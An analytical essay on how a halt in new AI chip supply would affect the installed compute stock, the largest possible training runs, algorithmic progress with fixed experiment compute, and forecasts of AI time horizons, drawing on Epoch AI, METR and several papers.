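The loss rate is the share of computing power that fails or that owners retire during the year. Epoch AI leaves losses out of its totals because sales have grown much faster than losses. In 2025, chip companies added about 13 million H100e to a stock of about 7 million. If a tenth of that older stock had failed during the year, the total would have been only about 0.7 million H100e lower.

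The table starts from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and ignores losses. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were 4.5 million H100e, an annual rate of 18 million. All figures are in millions of H100e.

| New supply | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace | 20 | 53 | 135 | 340 |
| Grows 1.5-fold a year | 20 | 43 | 78 | 131 |
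| Stays at 18 million a year | 20 | 38 | 56 | 74 |
| Falls to zero | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If buyers stopped raising their spending while performance per dollar kept improving at its recent rate of 1.49-fold a year, the computing power they buy each year would grow about 1.5-fold annually. The installed stock would still grow more than sixfold in three years.

With flat shipments, growth of the stock slows from 90% in the first year to 32% in the third. A larger stock loses more chips each year, so it eventually stops growing when annual losses equal new supply. Its size is then annual supply divided by the loss rate. With shipments of 18 million a year, that is 120 million H100e at a loss rate of 15% and 360 million at 5%. Even if shipments halved to 9 million a year, the stock would more than double in three years, before counting losses. A forecaster who allows for a "chip shortage" therefore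 has to say how severe it is, since most shortages would slow the growth of the stock without ending it.

A complete stop would also take time to have its full effect, because chips already sold would still be installed. By Epoch AI's estimates, if sales had ended on the last day of 2025, the running stock would still have grown by 25% with a one-quarter installation delay, or 67% with a two-quarter delay. If sales have kept growing 2.5-fold a year since then, 11 to 20 million H100e will be waiting for installation at the end of 2026. The upper figure equals all the capacity sold by the end of 2025.

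If the fabs stopped but the memory and packaging plants kept working, chips could keep shipping even longer, for nearly four months.

### How long the chips last

Rapid growth has kept the stock of installed chips young. If capacity triples every year, two thirds of it is less than a year old, eight ninths is less than two years old, and the average age is about 11 months. If supply stopped, the average age would rise by almost a year every year because no new chips would be added to lower it. Most of the chips would also near the end of their working lives at about the same time, so losses could be small at first and much larger later.

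Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales estimates puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia chip at three to six years. Suppose the stock tripled each year before new chips stopped arriving, and every chip fails exactly three years after its sale. The stock would then shrink by about 8% in the first year and 31% by the end of the second, and nothing would be left after the third. With a six-year lifespan, it would shrink by less than 4% in the first three years and by about a third in five.

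A chip's typical lifespan is a poor guide to how long it would stay in use if supply stopped, because owners often replace chips that still work. According to Epoch AI, leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a chip five years newer does about five times as much work with the same electricity. That gives a data centre short of power good reason to replace its old chips. If new chips stopped arriving, owners would no longer have that reason and could run the old ones until they broke or cost more to repair than they earned.

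Data on training runs have a similar limitation. For each chip design, Epoch AI measured the time from its release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest. The median was 3.9 years, and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. But this is the age of the design, and a developer may have bought the chips years after its release. Developers also had newer chips to move to.

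Older chips remain useful at the frontier even when newer ones are available. The think tank IFP found that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, although the newer Blackwell generation by then made up almost twice as much installed computing power as Hopper.

#### The depreciation dispute

In late 2025, investors began to argue about how long AI chips last. Companies spread a chip's cost over its expected useful life, so assuming a longer life lowers the yearly expense and raises reported profits. Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused large technology companies of overstating how long their chips would last. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

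Ma (2025) reported in *What happens to old AI chips?* that the research firm Alpine Macro thought the fears were overstated. The firm said that better software can make Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was originally, and that many inference jobs don't need the latest hardware. It added that Google was still running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization.

In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a 2026 podcast interview, Dylan Patel said that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. If customers could get as many newer chips as they wanted, he said, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027, because each new generation does much more work per dollar. But he had seen AI developers agree to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for two or three years.

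Patel attributes this to scarcity. When customers can't get enough new chips, the rent for an old one depends on how much it can earn, and better models have raised that amount. GPT-5.4 has fewer active parameters than GPT-4, so an H100 can produce more text with it, and the text is better.

The rental prices support Patel's side, although his $2.40 is the top of the range and prices could fall if supply catches up. Burry expects old chips to lose their value because better ones replace them, so his argument would mostly not apply if new chips stopped arriving. Scarcity would make old chips more valuable, and owners would have more reason to repair them.

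#### Failures and spare parts

Chips also break. Patel's cost estimate includes spare parts and technicians who swap hardware, so operators evidently expect some failures. Some faults interrupt a training run without destroying a chip. If a cable or power supply fails, for example, technicians can replace it and restart the run, as long as they have spares. Other factories could keep making many of these parts if the stop affected only the logic fabs. If it affected the wider electronics industry, operators would have to take parts from some servers to keep others running.

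Google's old TPUs show that some chips can work for seven or eight years, but they don't show how many of the original chips have survived. At a loss rate of 5% a year, about two thirds would be left after seven and a half years. At 15% a year, about 30% would be left. Google could run the surviving chips at full utilization in either case.

The next table applies these two rates to a stock of 20 million H100e with no new supply. The rates are illustrative, and real losses would probably rise as the chips age.

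| Years after the stop | Stock left at 5% a year | Stock left at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 million | 17.0 million |
| 3 | 17.1 million | 12.3 million |
| 5 | 15.5 million | 8.9 million |
| 10 | 12.0 million | 3.9 million |
| Half-life | about 13 years | about 4 years |

Over the first few years, even losses at the higher rate of 15% a year matter less than the end of growth. Three years of such losses would remove 39% of the stock. If the stock grew as fast as training compute, fivefold a year, it would recover from that loss in less than four months. A small supply of new chips would offset the losses. To keep the stock at 20 million H100e, owners would need to add 3 million a year, two thirds of what chip companies sold in the last quarter of 2025.

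### How large a training run could become

A developer with a fixed number of chips can still train a larger model by training for longer, moving chips over from inference and experiments, or using each chip more efficiently. It can also rent chips from others or link several data centres.

GPT-4.5 took only about a sixth of the compute that OpenAI's chips at the end of 2024 could have supplied in 90 days. If OpenAI had used half of those chips for 90 days, the run could have been almost three times as large. Training for nine months, about as long as a run can usefully last, would have tripled it again. OpenAI could therefore have trained a model with more than eight times the compute of GPT-4.5 without any new chips.

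The same calculation gives a ceiling on training compute for larger groups of chips. Each row of the table assumes a nine-month run at 40% utilization, with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100e. The last column shows how long training compute would take to reach the ceiling if it grew fivefold each year from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Chips in the run | H100e | Training compute | Multiple of Grok 4 | Years of fivefold growth |
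|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | 0.85 million | 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 16 | 1.7 |
| Largest known data centre | 1.5 million | 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 28 | 2.1 |
| Half of the five leading developers' chips, end of 2025 | 3 million | 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 57 | 2.5 |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP | about 370 | 3.7 |

These are calculations of what the hardware could do. Nobody is likely to attempt the last one, because it would require every AI chip in the world, including those in China and those used to select advertisements on social networks. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, fivefold growth would reach OpenAI's ceiling in spring 2027 and the world's in early 2029.

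At fivefold annual growth, training compute doubles about every five months, so doubling the stock of chips would extend these dates by only about five months. If about 42 million H100e are running at the end of 2026, as recent sales growth implies, the world's ceiling on training compute rises to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which growth at that rate would reach 4.1 years after Grok 4.

Other changes in the assumptions have similarly small effects. A developer would lose about two months if utilization were 30% instead of 40%, and could gain up to five months by moving all of its training from 16-bit to 8-bit operations. It could make that switch only once, and Epoch AI sees little or no room for number formats to shrink below the 8 or 4 bits common today.

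The unpublished size of today's largest run makes a bigger difference. If it has reached 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as unbroken fivefold growth implies, developers have already used about 1.3 years of the headroom in the table, and the first row's ceiling is only twice the size of that run.

Developers also have more chips now than at the end of 2025. If OpenAI quadruples its computing power during 2026, it will have about 7 million H100e at the end of the year. Half of them could perform about 3.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months. That is 65 times the compute of Grok 4, or 2.6 years of growth at fivefold per year. If the current record is instead 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, it is eight times the record, or 1.3 years of growth. If the supply of new chips stopped at the end of 2026, a reasonable estimate of one developer's headroom would therefore be one to three years of growth, before allowing for the practical obstacles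 to such a run.

### Bringing the chips together

A training run too large for one developer would need chips from several owners. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. So an agreement among a few companies, or an order from the American government, could in principle give one project access to a large part of the world's AI compute.

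Without such an agreement, developers would have to outbid other customers, and many chips are already rented out on long contracts. Patel says CoreWeave has rented out more than 98% of its compute for terms of over three years, and most of OpenAI's contracts last five. Other customers' contracts last six months to three years. As those end, the chips go to whoever will pay the most, so the leading developers could gradually take over more of a fixed stock. They would bid against each other as well as against smaller companies.

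The chips also differ in the software they need and the links that connect them. Nvidia chips make up about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and most of the rest is chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Using only Nvidia chips would lower the ceiling on the largest possible training run by about a third, which equals about three months of growth at fivefold a year.

The distance between data centres is a harder problem. In September 2026, the 86 data centres that Epoch AI tracked held an estimated 44% of global AI compute, so even the largest sites each held a small part of it. The record for a single site rose from 100,000 H100e in September 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025 and has since reached about 1.5 million. If new chips stopped arriving, the record could rise further only while data centres installed the last deliveries, or if owners moved chips from other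 sites to one with enough power and cooling for them.

The alternative is to train across several sites, as Google and OpenAI have already done. Links between distant sites carry less data than links inside one building, so chips spend more time waiting. The world's ceiling is more than nine times the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at which data movement becomes a bottleneck in a three-month run. A nine-month run could be larger before reaching that bottleneck, because it needs fewer chips for the same total, but 40% utilization still seems optimistic. At 20%, the ceiling would be half as high. Beyond some point, extra chips would add almost nothing.

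### The cost of moving chips from inference

A developer that uses half its chips for one training run has to take them from other work. OpenAI split its chips evenly between inference and R&D in 2025. To use half of them for one run without reducing inference, it would have had to stop all its experiments, which would have slowed its search for better methods. Taking the chips from inference instead would have left almost nothing to serve its roughly one billion users.

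Patel's figures allow a rough estimate of the lost revenue. He calculated that Anthropic would need about $40 billion of inference compute to support an additional $60 billion in revenue, or four gigawatts at roughly $10 billion a year each. One gigawatt of inference therefore supports about $15 billion of revenue a year. With Nvidia's GB200 chips, a gigawatt provides about 1.2 million H100e. A developer that moved this gigawatt to training for nine months would get about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP and lose about $11 billion of revenue. It would also pay $7.5 billion in rent for those months, so the total cost of the run would be about 2.5 times the rent.

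Anthropic's stock-market filing suggests an even higher cost. The company spent at most $2.4 billion on compute for serving customers in the first half of 2026, and by the end of March its revenue had reached a rate of $7.5 billion a quarter. One quarter's revenue at that rate is more than three times those six months of spending, whereas Patel's figures imply only $1.50 of revenue per dollar of inference compute. The comparison is imperfect because cloud companies also run Anthropic's models on their own chips and share the revenue.

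The cost of running AI models would probably rise if new chips stopped arriving. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. New chips have been especially important for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first estimate also accounts for memory and the links between chips. A supply stop would end those hardware gains while demand was still growing.

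Better software could free some of the chips used for inference. The cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Some of that decline came from newer chips, but smaller models and better software would continue to lower costs on old ones. If software doubled the output of each chip, a developer could serve the same demand with half as many and use the rest for training. So far, though, customers have responded to cheaper and better models by using them far more.

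A developer would therefore have to weigh a larger model against the customers it would lose during training. If it expected deliveries to resume within a year, it might keep serving customers and postpone the larger run. In a longer stop, it would have more reason to start the larger run, because waiting would not bring more chips.

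## Whether algorithms keep improving when compute is fixed

Once a developer is using all the compute its chips can supply, only better algorithms can raise its effective compute. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, effective compute would still triple annually instead of growing 15-fold. If algorithmic progress also stopped, effective compute would stop growing.

Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which need chips. If the supply of new chips stopped, they could keep using the research chips they have today. But the threefold rate of improvement comes from years in which developers kept adding staff and compute for experiments, and that rate might not continue with a fixed research budget.

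### Why the same effort may find less each year

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe algorithmic progress with this equation:

yearly improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research effort (labour and experiment compute combined), and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, so steady percentage growth requires ever more effort.

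As an illustration, if φ is 0 and λ is 1, constant effort adds the same absolute amount to A every year. If A starts at 1 and is tripling every year when effort stops growing, it reaches about 2.1 after one year and 4.3 after three, compared with 27 after three years if effort had kept growing. Three years of fixed effort would produce about as much progress as 16 months at the old rate. If φ is 0.5, A reaches about 7 after three years. On either assumption, algorithms keep improving for years, but their percentage growth rate falls.

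### Methods that only pay at large scale

A method that works well in a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP may be useless in a small one. Some of what analysts measure as algorithmic progress may therefore come from old methods working better as runs get larger, and that part would stop if runs stopped growing.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted well-known advances by whether their gains depend on compute. They compared each method with its predecessor at low and high compute. They called a method compute-independent if the gain was similar at both levels, and compute-dependent if the method helped little or did worse at low compute but helped a lot at high compute. They measured the gain as the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new one needs for the same performance, so a figure below 1 means the new method is worse.

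Most of the methods concern attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate each token to the others. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the others, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing data between parts of the mechanism. Rotary embeddings encode each token's position in the text. Layer normalization keeps the signals inside the network within a steady range. FlashAttention does the usual arithmetic but moves less data around the chip.

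| Method | Sorted as | Gain estimated from earlier papers | Gain in test, 50 million parameters | Gain in test, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
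| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three combined | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues concluded that models could keep improving even if the world's compute froze, although the largest advances had depended on scale. Their experiments support this only weakly. They tested five methods at two model sizes, both tiny by current standards, and stopped each run after 50,000 steps, although the full-size model needs about 600,000 to finish training. They did not test the transformer or mixture of experts, which had the largest gains in their survey. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods also fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes can't establish a trend, but the drop counts against calling these methods compute-independent.

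In the larger model, the dependent methods sparse attention and multi-query attention both reached a lower error than the baseline. By the study's definition, that should mean a gain of at least 1, but the results table lists both gains as slightly below 1.

Measuring gains in FLOP also misses some of the improvements that would matter most to a developer short of chips. FlashAttention saves almost no operations, but it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the small model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one. Multi-query attention does not improve training efficiency, but in its original test it made text generation about 12 times as fast. Either saving would free chips for experiments.

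In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested more carefully whether some methods' advantage grows with compute. They trained models of many sizes and tuned the learning rate separately for each. They wanted to explain an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that training had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The 2024 paper had also looked for this effect but judged it negligible.

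At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues found only a fraction of the gain. The changes they tested would have given a 21.7-fold improvement if their individual benefits multiplied, but together they gave 7.9-fold. Even after adding generous estimates from other papers for better data, tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and mixture of experts, the total was less than 100-fold.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks researchers commonly used for language before 2017. The transformer's advantage grew steadily with compute. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of the compute used to train a notable model in 2023, and found that the switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better rule for balancing model size against training data, which researchers adopted in 2022, contributed a factor of 3.7, and its benefit also grows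 with scale. All other improvements together contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplying these factors gives about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

The extrapolation is long because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the result a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the slopes by 25% either way and found that the two changes kept a majority share. They acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. Their account ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which have since become a large part of progress.

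A supply stop would not eliminate 88% of algorithmic progress. By the same extrapolation, the transformer was already worth a factor of about 77 at 2017 scale, so more than half of its eventual gain, measured logarithmically, came with the invention and the rest came from using it in larger runs. Developers would also keep the gains they already have, since a supply stop would not shrink their training runs.

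Fixing training compute would remove the efficiency growth that comes from scale alone. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer design with more compute every year. Its efficiency rises 63% a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't rise relative to an ordinary transformer. If the training runs stopped growing, the 63% would also fall to zero, even though developers hadn't run out of ideas.

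Methods that help mainly at large scale are also harder to discover. One that looks unremarkable in a small experiment may be as important as the transformer, and a developer has to commit many chips to find out. A developer with a fixed stock has to take those chips from other experiments or from serving customers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for the extreme case. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. If capability instead equals min(A, T) × T, better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. With both at 100, doubling A adds no capability until more chips raise T.

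The same work also offers a more hopeful reading of the evidence. Researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because developers were scaling up and wanted such methods. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that work at the scale they have. This is plausible, and the record can't rule it out, because nearly all of it comes from a period of rapid scaling. Forecasts based on past progress could therefore be too high or too low if the supply of new chips stopped.

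### How far labour can replace compute

Developers with a fixed number of chips could still hire more researchers, or use AI systems to do more of the research. How much this would help depends on whether labour can take the place of experiments. Tom Davidson, whose Full Takeoff Model appeared among the forecasts above, has examined the question with a standard production function from economics. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

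research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Today's levels of labour, compute and research effort are each set to 1. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which stays constant however much of each input a developer uses.

With compute fixed and ρ at −0.2, research effort has a ceiling. As labour grows, labour^−0.2 shrinks towards zero, which leaves only the ½ from compute. Raising ½ to the power 1/(−0.2), or −5, gives 32. However many researchers the developer adds, its research effort can never exceed 32 times today's level. The table shows how the result changes with ρ when compute stays fixed:

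| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | None |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The choice of ρ matters much less for modest increases in labour than for large ones. Ten times as many researchers would speed up research by a factor of 1.8 to 4.6, depending on ρ, while a thousand times as many would speed it up by a factor of 2 to 330. Research would not need to reach the ceiling of 32 to transform the field, since even a third of that speed would be enough.

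People disagree about ρ, which describes how easily labour can substitute for chips, because there are reasonable arguments on both sides. Researchers with more time can design experiments better, drop the unpromising ones and learn more from small runs, which makes labour a good substitute. But they eventually have to test ideas at scale, and extra labour can't replace those tests.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily compute can replace research labour, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that period, so firms should have shifted strongly towards it if the two are good substitutes. A regression on 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58. This means that labour and compute replace each other easily, and that fixed compute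 puts no ceiling on algorithmic progress.

The other version assumes that useful experiments have to be near the size of frontier models. It therefore divides research compute by the compute of a frontier training run, because each experiment takes more compute as models get larger. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

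The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most firms' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, every firm could run the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year. The second regression therefore can't use variation in experiments to estimate how firms trade them for researchers, and Whitfill and Wu warn that its estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is more reliable, but it comes from years in which compute per employee soared, so it is weak evidence about a future in which compute stays fixed and labour multiplies.

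Under the second version, only the number of near-frontier experiments matters. A halt in chip supply need not reduce that number, because the frontier run stops growing along with the research budget. Progress could continue at roughly its old pace until ideas became harder to find. The number would fall if the developer used its headroom to enlarge the final run. A run three times as large, with the same research compute, leaves a third as many experiments at that scale.

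### AI researchers on the same chips

Human labour grows slowly, so a ceiling at a thousand times the current workforce would normally have little practical effect. It matters if AI systems can do the research, because better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find better algorithms. If this loop sustains itself without new chips, the result is a software-driven intelligence explosion, also called a software-only singularity.

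Whitfill and Wu work out when progress can explode if AI fully replaces human researchers and all compute stays fixed. If labour and compute are good substitutes (σ above 1), progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1, meaning that the extra research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The illustration with φ at 0 and λ at 1 is exactly on the border. Whitfill and Wu cite earlier work that found a sum above 1 possible, but the evidence was mixed.

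If labour and compute are poor substitutes (σ below 1), an explosion requires φ to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers. The argument over a software-driven explosion therefore depends largely on σ, and the available data give estimates of either 2.6 or about zero.

Most forecasts don't require an explosion in this mathematical sense. Suppose AI systems do all the research labour, and better methods let the same chips run three times as many of them each year. After three years there would be 27 times as many. Research effort would be about four times its starting level with ρ at −0.2, and about 2.8 times with ρ at −0.5. Either increase would fall short of an explosion but could make up for much of the slowdown from fixed experiment compute.

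AI systems doing research would also compete with experiments for chips, as would paying customers, whereas human researchers don't need accelerators to think. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would have to choose between running more AI researchers and giving them more compute for experiments. If the two are poor substitutes, it would need plenty of both.

When AI automates only part of research, the work left to humans is another bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, some of them only by humans. In the model, AI progress speeds up research by producing more AI work per unit of compute and by shrinking the share of human-only tasks. Producing more AI work per unit of compute helps much less if people remain the bottleneck. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments,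 so it can't show whether fixed hardware would prevent an intelligence explosion.

### Anthropic's faster pace

The best recent evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and published its report on 5 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

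The main public evidence for the speed-up is Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. If Anthropic's pace did double and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the company would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

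Employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If staff report working 12 times as fast but the company progresses only twice as fast, there could well be a bottleneck elsewhere, such as experiment compute. The employees could also have answered the polls carelessly. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

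METR looked directly for bottlenecks and saw no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and that it was not confident in the result. Outsiders can't check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

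The index has weaknesses too. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison.

METR found that Anthropic's compute growth had not sped up. But as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic was using more compute all along. The AI systems that helped its researchers also ran on chips. Some of the 80% that METR attributes to AI may therefore depend on growth in Anthropic's stock of chips, and a supply stop would remove that part.

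The finding still counts against the strictest view of compute as a bottleneck, which holds that extra labour is nearly useless without extra experiments. If that were true, AI assistance could hardly have sped up research this much while compute grew at its old rate. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity said that a very large part of the acceleration appeared to come from gains in compute efficiency. Such gains would remain if the supply of new chips stopped, because more efficient methods also work on old chips.

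### A halt and a cut

If the supply of new chips stops, a developer keeps the chips it already uses, but a war, a regulator or a lost rental contract could take some of those away. Losing chips does more damage than getting no new ones, especially once AI systems do the research. One estimate published on the forum LessWrong is that cutting a developer's compute to a fifth would slow its progress by a factor of about 2 if its researchers were human and about 3.5 if they were AI systems. In both cases the developer could run far fewer experiments, but AI researchers also run on chips, so it would lose research labour as well.

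The estimate is rough, but it allows a comparison with ordinary wear. If the relationship holds for smaller cuts, progress varies with compute to the power 0.43 for human researchers and 0.78 for automated ones. The table applies these exponents to a stock that has received no new chips for three years:

| Annual losses | Stock left after three years | Slowdown with human researchers | Slowdown with automated researchers |
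|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 1.07 times | 1.13 times |
| 15% | 61% | 1.23 times | 1.46 times |

These slowdowns add to any slowdown that occurs because ideas get harder to find. If 15% of chips wear out each year, wear alone would take about ten years to reduce the stock by four fifths. A developer that stopped receiving new chips would therefore do better for most of the first decade than one that lost four fifths of its chips at the start.

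## How forecast dates move when compute growth slows or stops

If compute stops growing, algorithms improve more slowly and AI milestones arrive later. Two models estimate the delay. The first, from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, November 2025), links METR's time horizon directly to compute. The second, the AI Futures Model, also accounts for research done by AI systems.

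### From compute growth to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues start from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is the quality of algorithms, and C is training compute, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. In the second equation, E is experiment compute, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms improve. This is the research equation from the discussion of algorithmic progress, with φ = 1 − β and experiment compute as the only input, so it leaves out both human and AI researchers.

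Dividing the second equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to A^(−β) × E^λ. More experiment compute raises that rate, and past progress lowers it. The two effects balance when algorithms grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. At recent rates of compute growth, any gap between the actual rate and the balanced rate halves within months, so the paper assumes the two effects always balance.

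The growth rate of the time horizon is then

horizon growth = γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. All the growth rates here are logarithmic. If training and experiment compute both keep a fixed share of total research and development (R&D) compute, the formula simplifies to

horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

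If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth on a logarithmic scale, halving compute growth also halves horizon growth. Suppose a developer's R&D compute has grown fourfold a year while time horizons doubled every seven months. If compute growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, which is 29% of its old logarithmic rate, the doubling time for horizons lengthens to about two years.

The result holds only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it has, because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, which would have been an odd coincidence if γ had been drifting. They estimated OpenAI's compute from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's spending estimates, converting dollars to FLOP with some guesswork about chips, prices and utilization. On a logarithmic chart, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons follow roughly straight lines with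 nearly the same slope.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, then among models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the slope should be the same for every family of models. This prediction doesn't depend on history.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, since each family includes several sizes trained in much the same way. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted a single slope to the resulting 30 data points, allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation in time horizon (R² = 0.906).

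The fit flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all the Llama 3.1 models on the same text, which left the larger ones with less data per parameter than ideal. The paper therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training error with a better balance of size and data. This raised the R² to 0.949 and gave a γ of about 0.454, which means that a tenfold increase in effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

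The result is good evidence that more training compute lengthens time horizons at a fairly steady rate, over about four orders of magnitude. But it comes from two families of open models, and it tests only the first equation. It can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, because the comparison holds algorithms fixed. Historical data can't settle the question either, because OpenAI's staff grew along with its compute.

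An appendix adds human researchers to the second equation. It gives labour about two thirds of the weight and compute one third, and takes λ/β to be about 0.95. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. Labour makes so little difference, despite its large weight, because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute. Training compute also affects the horizon directly, not only through research. Labour would matter more if an AI workforce multiplied every year, but according to the paper, its model would stop working at that point.

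### OpenAI's spending plans

To model a realistic slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing as fast as in the last year of the projection. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at about its previous rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that.

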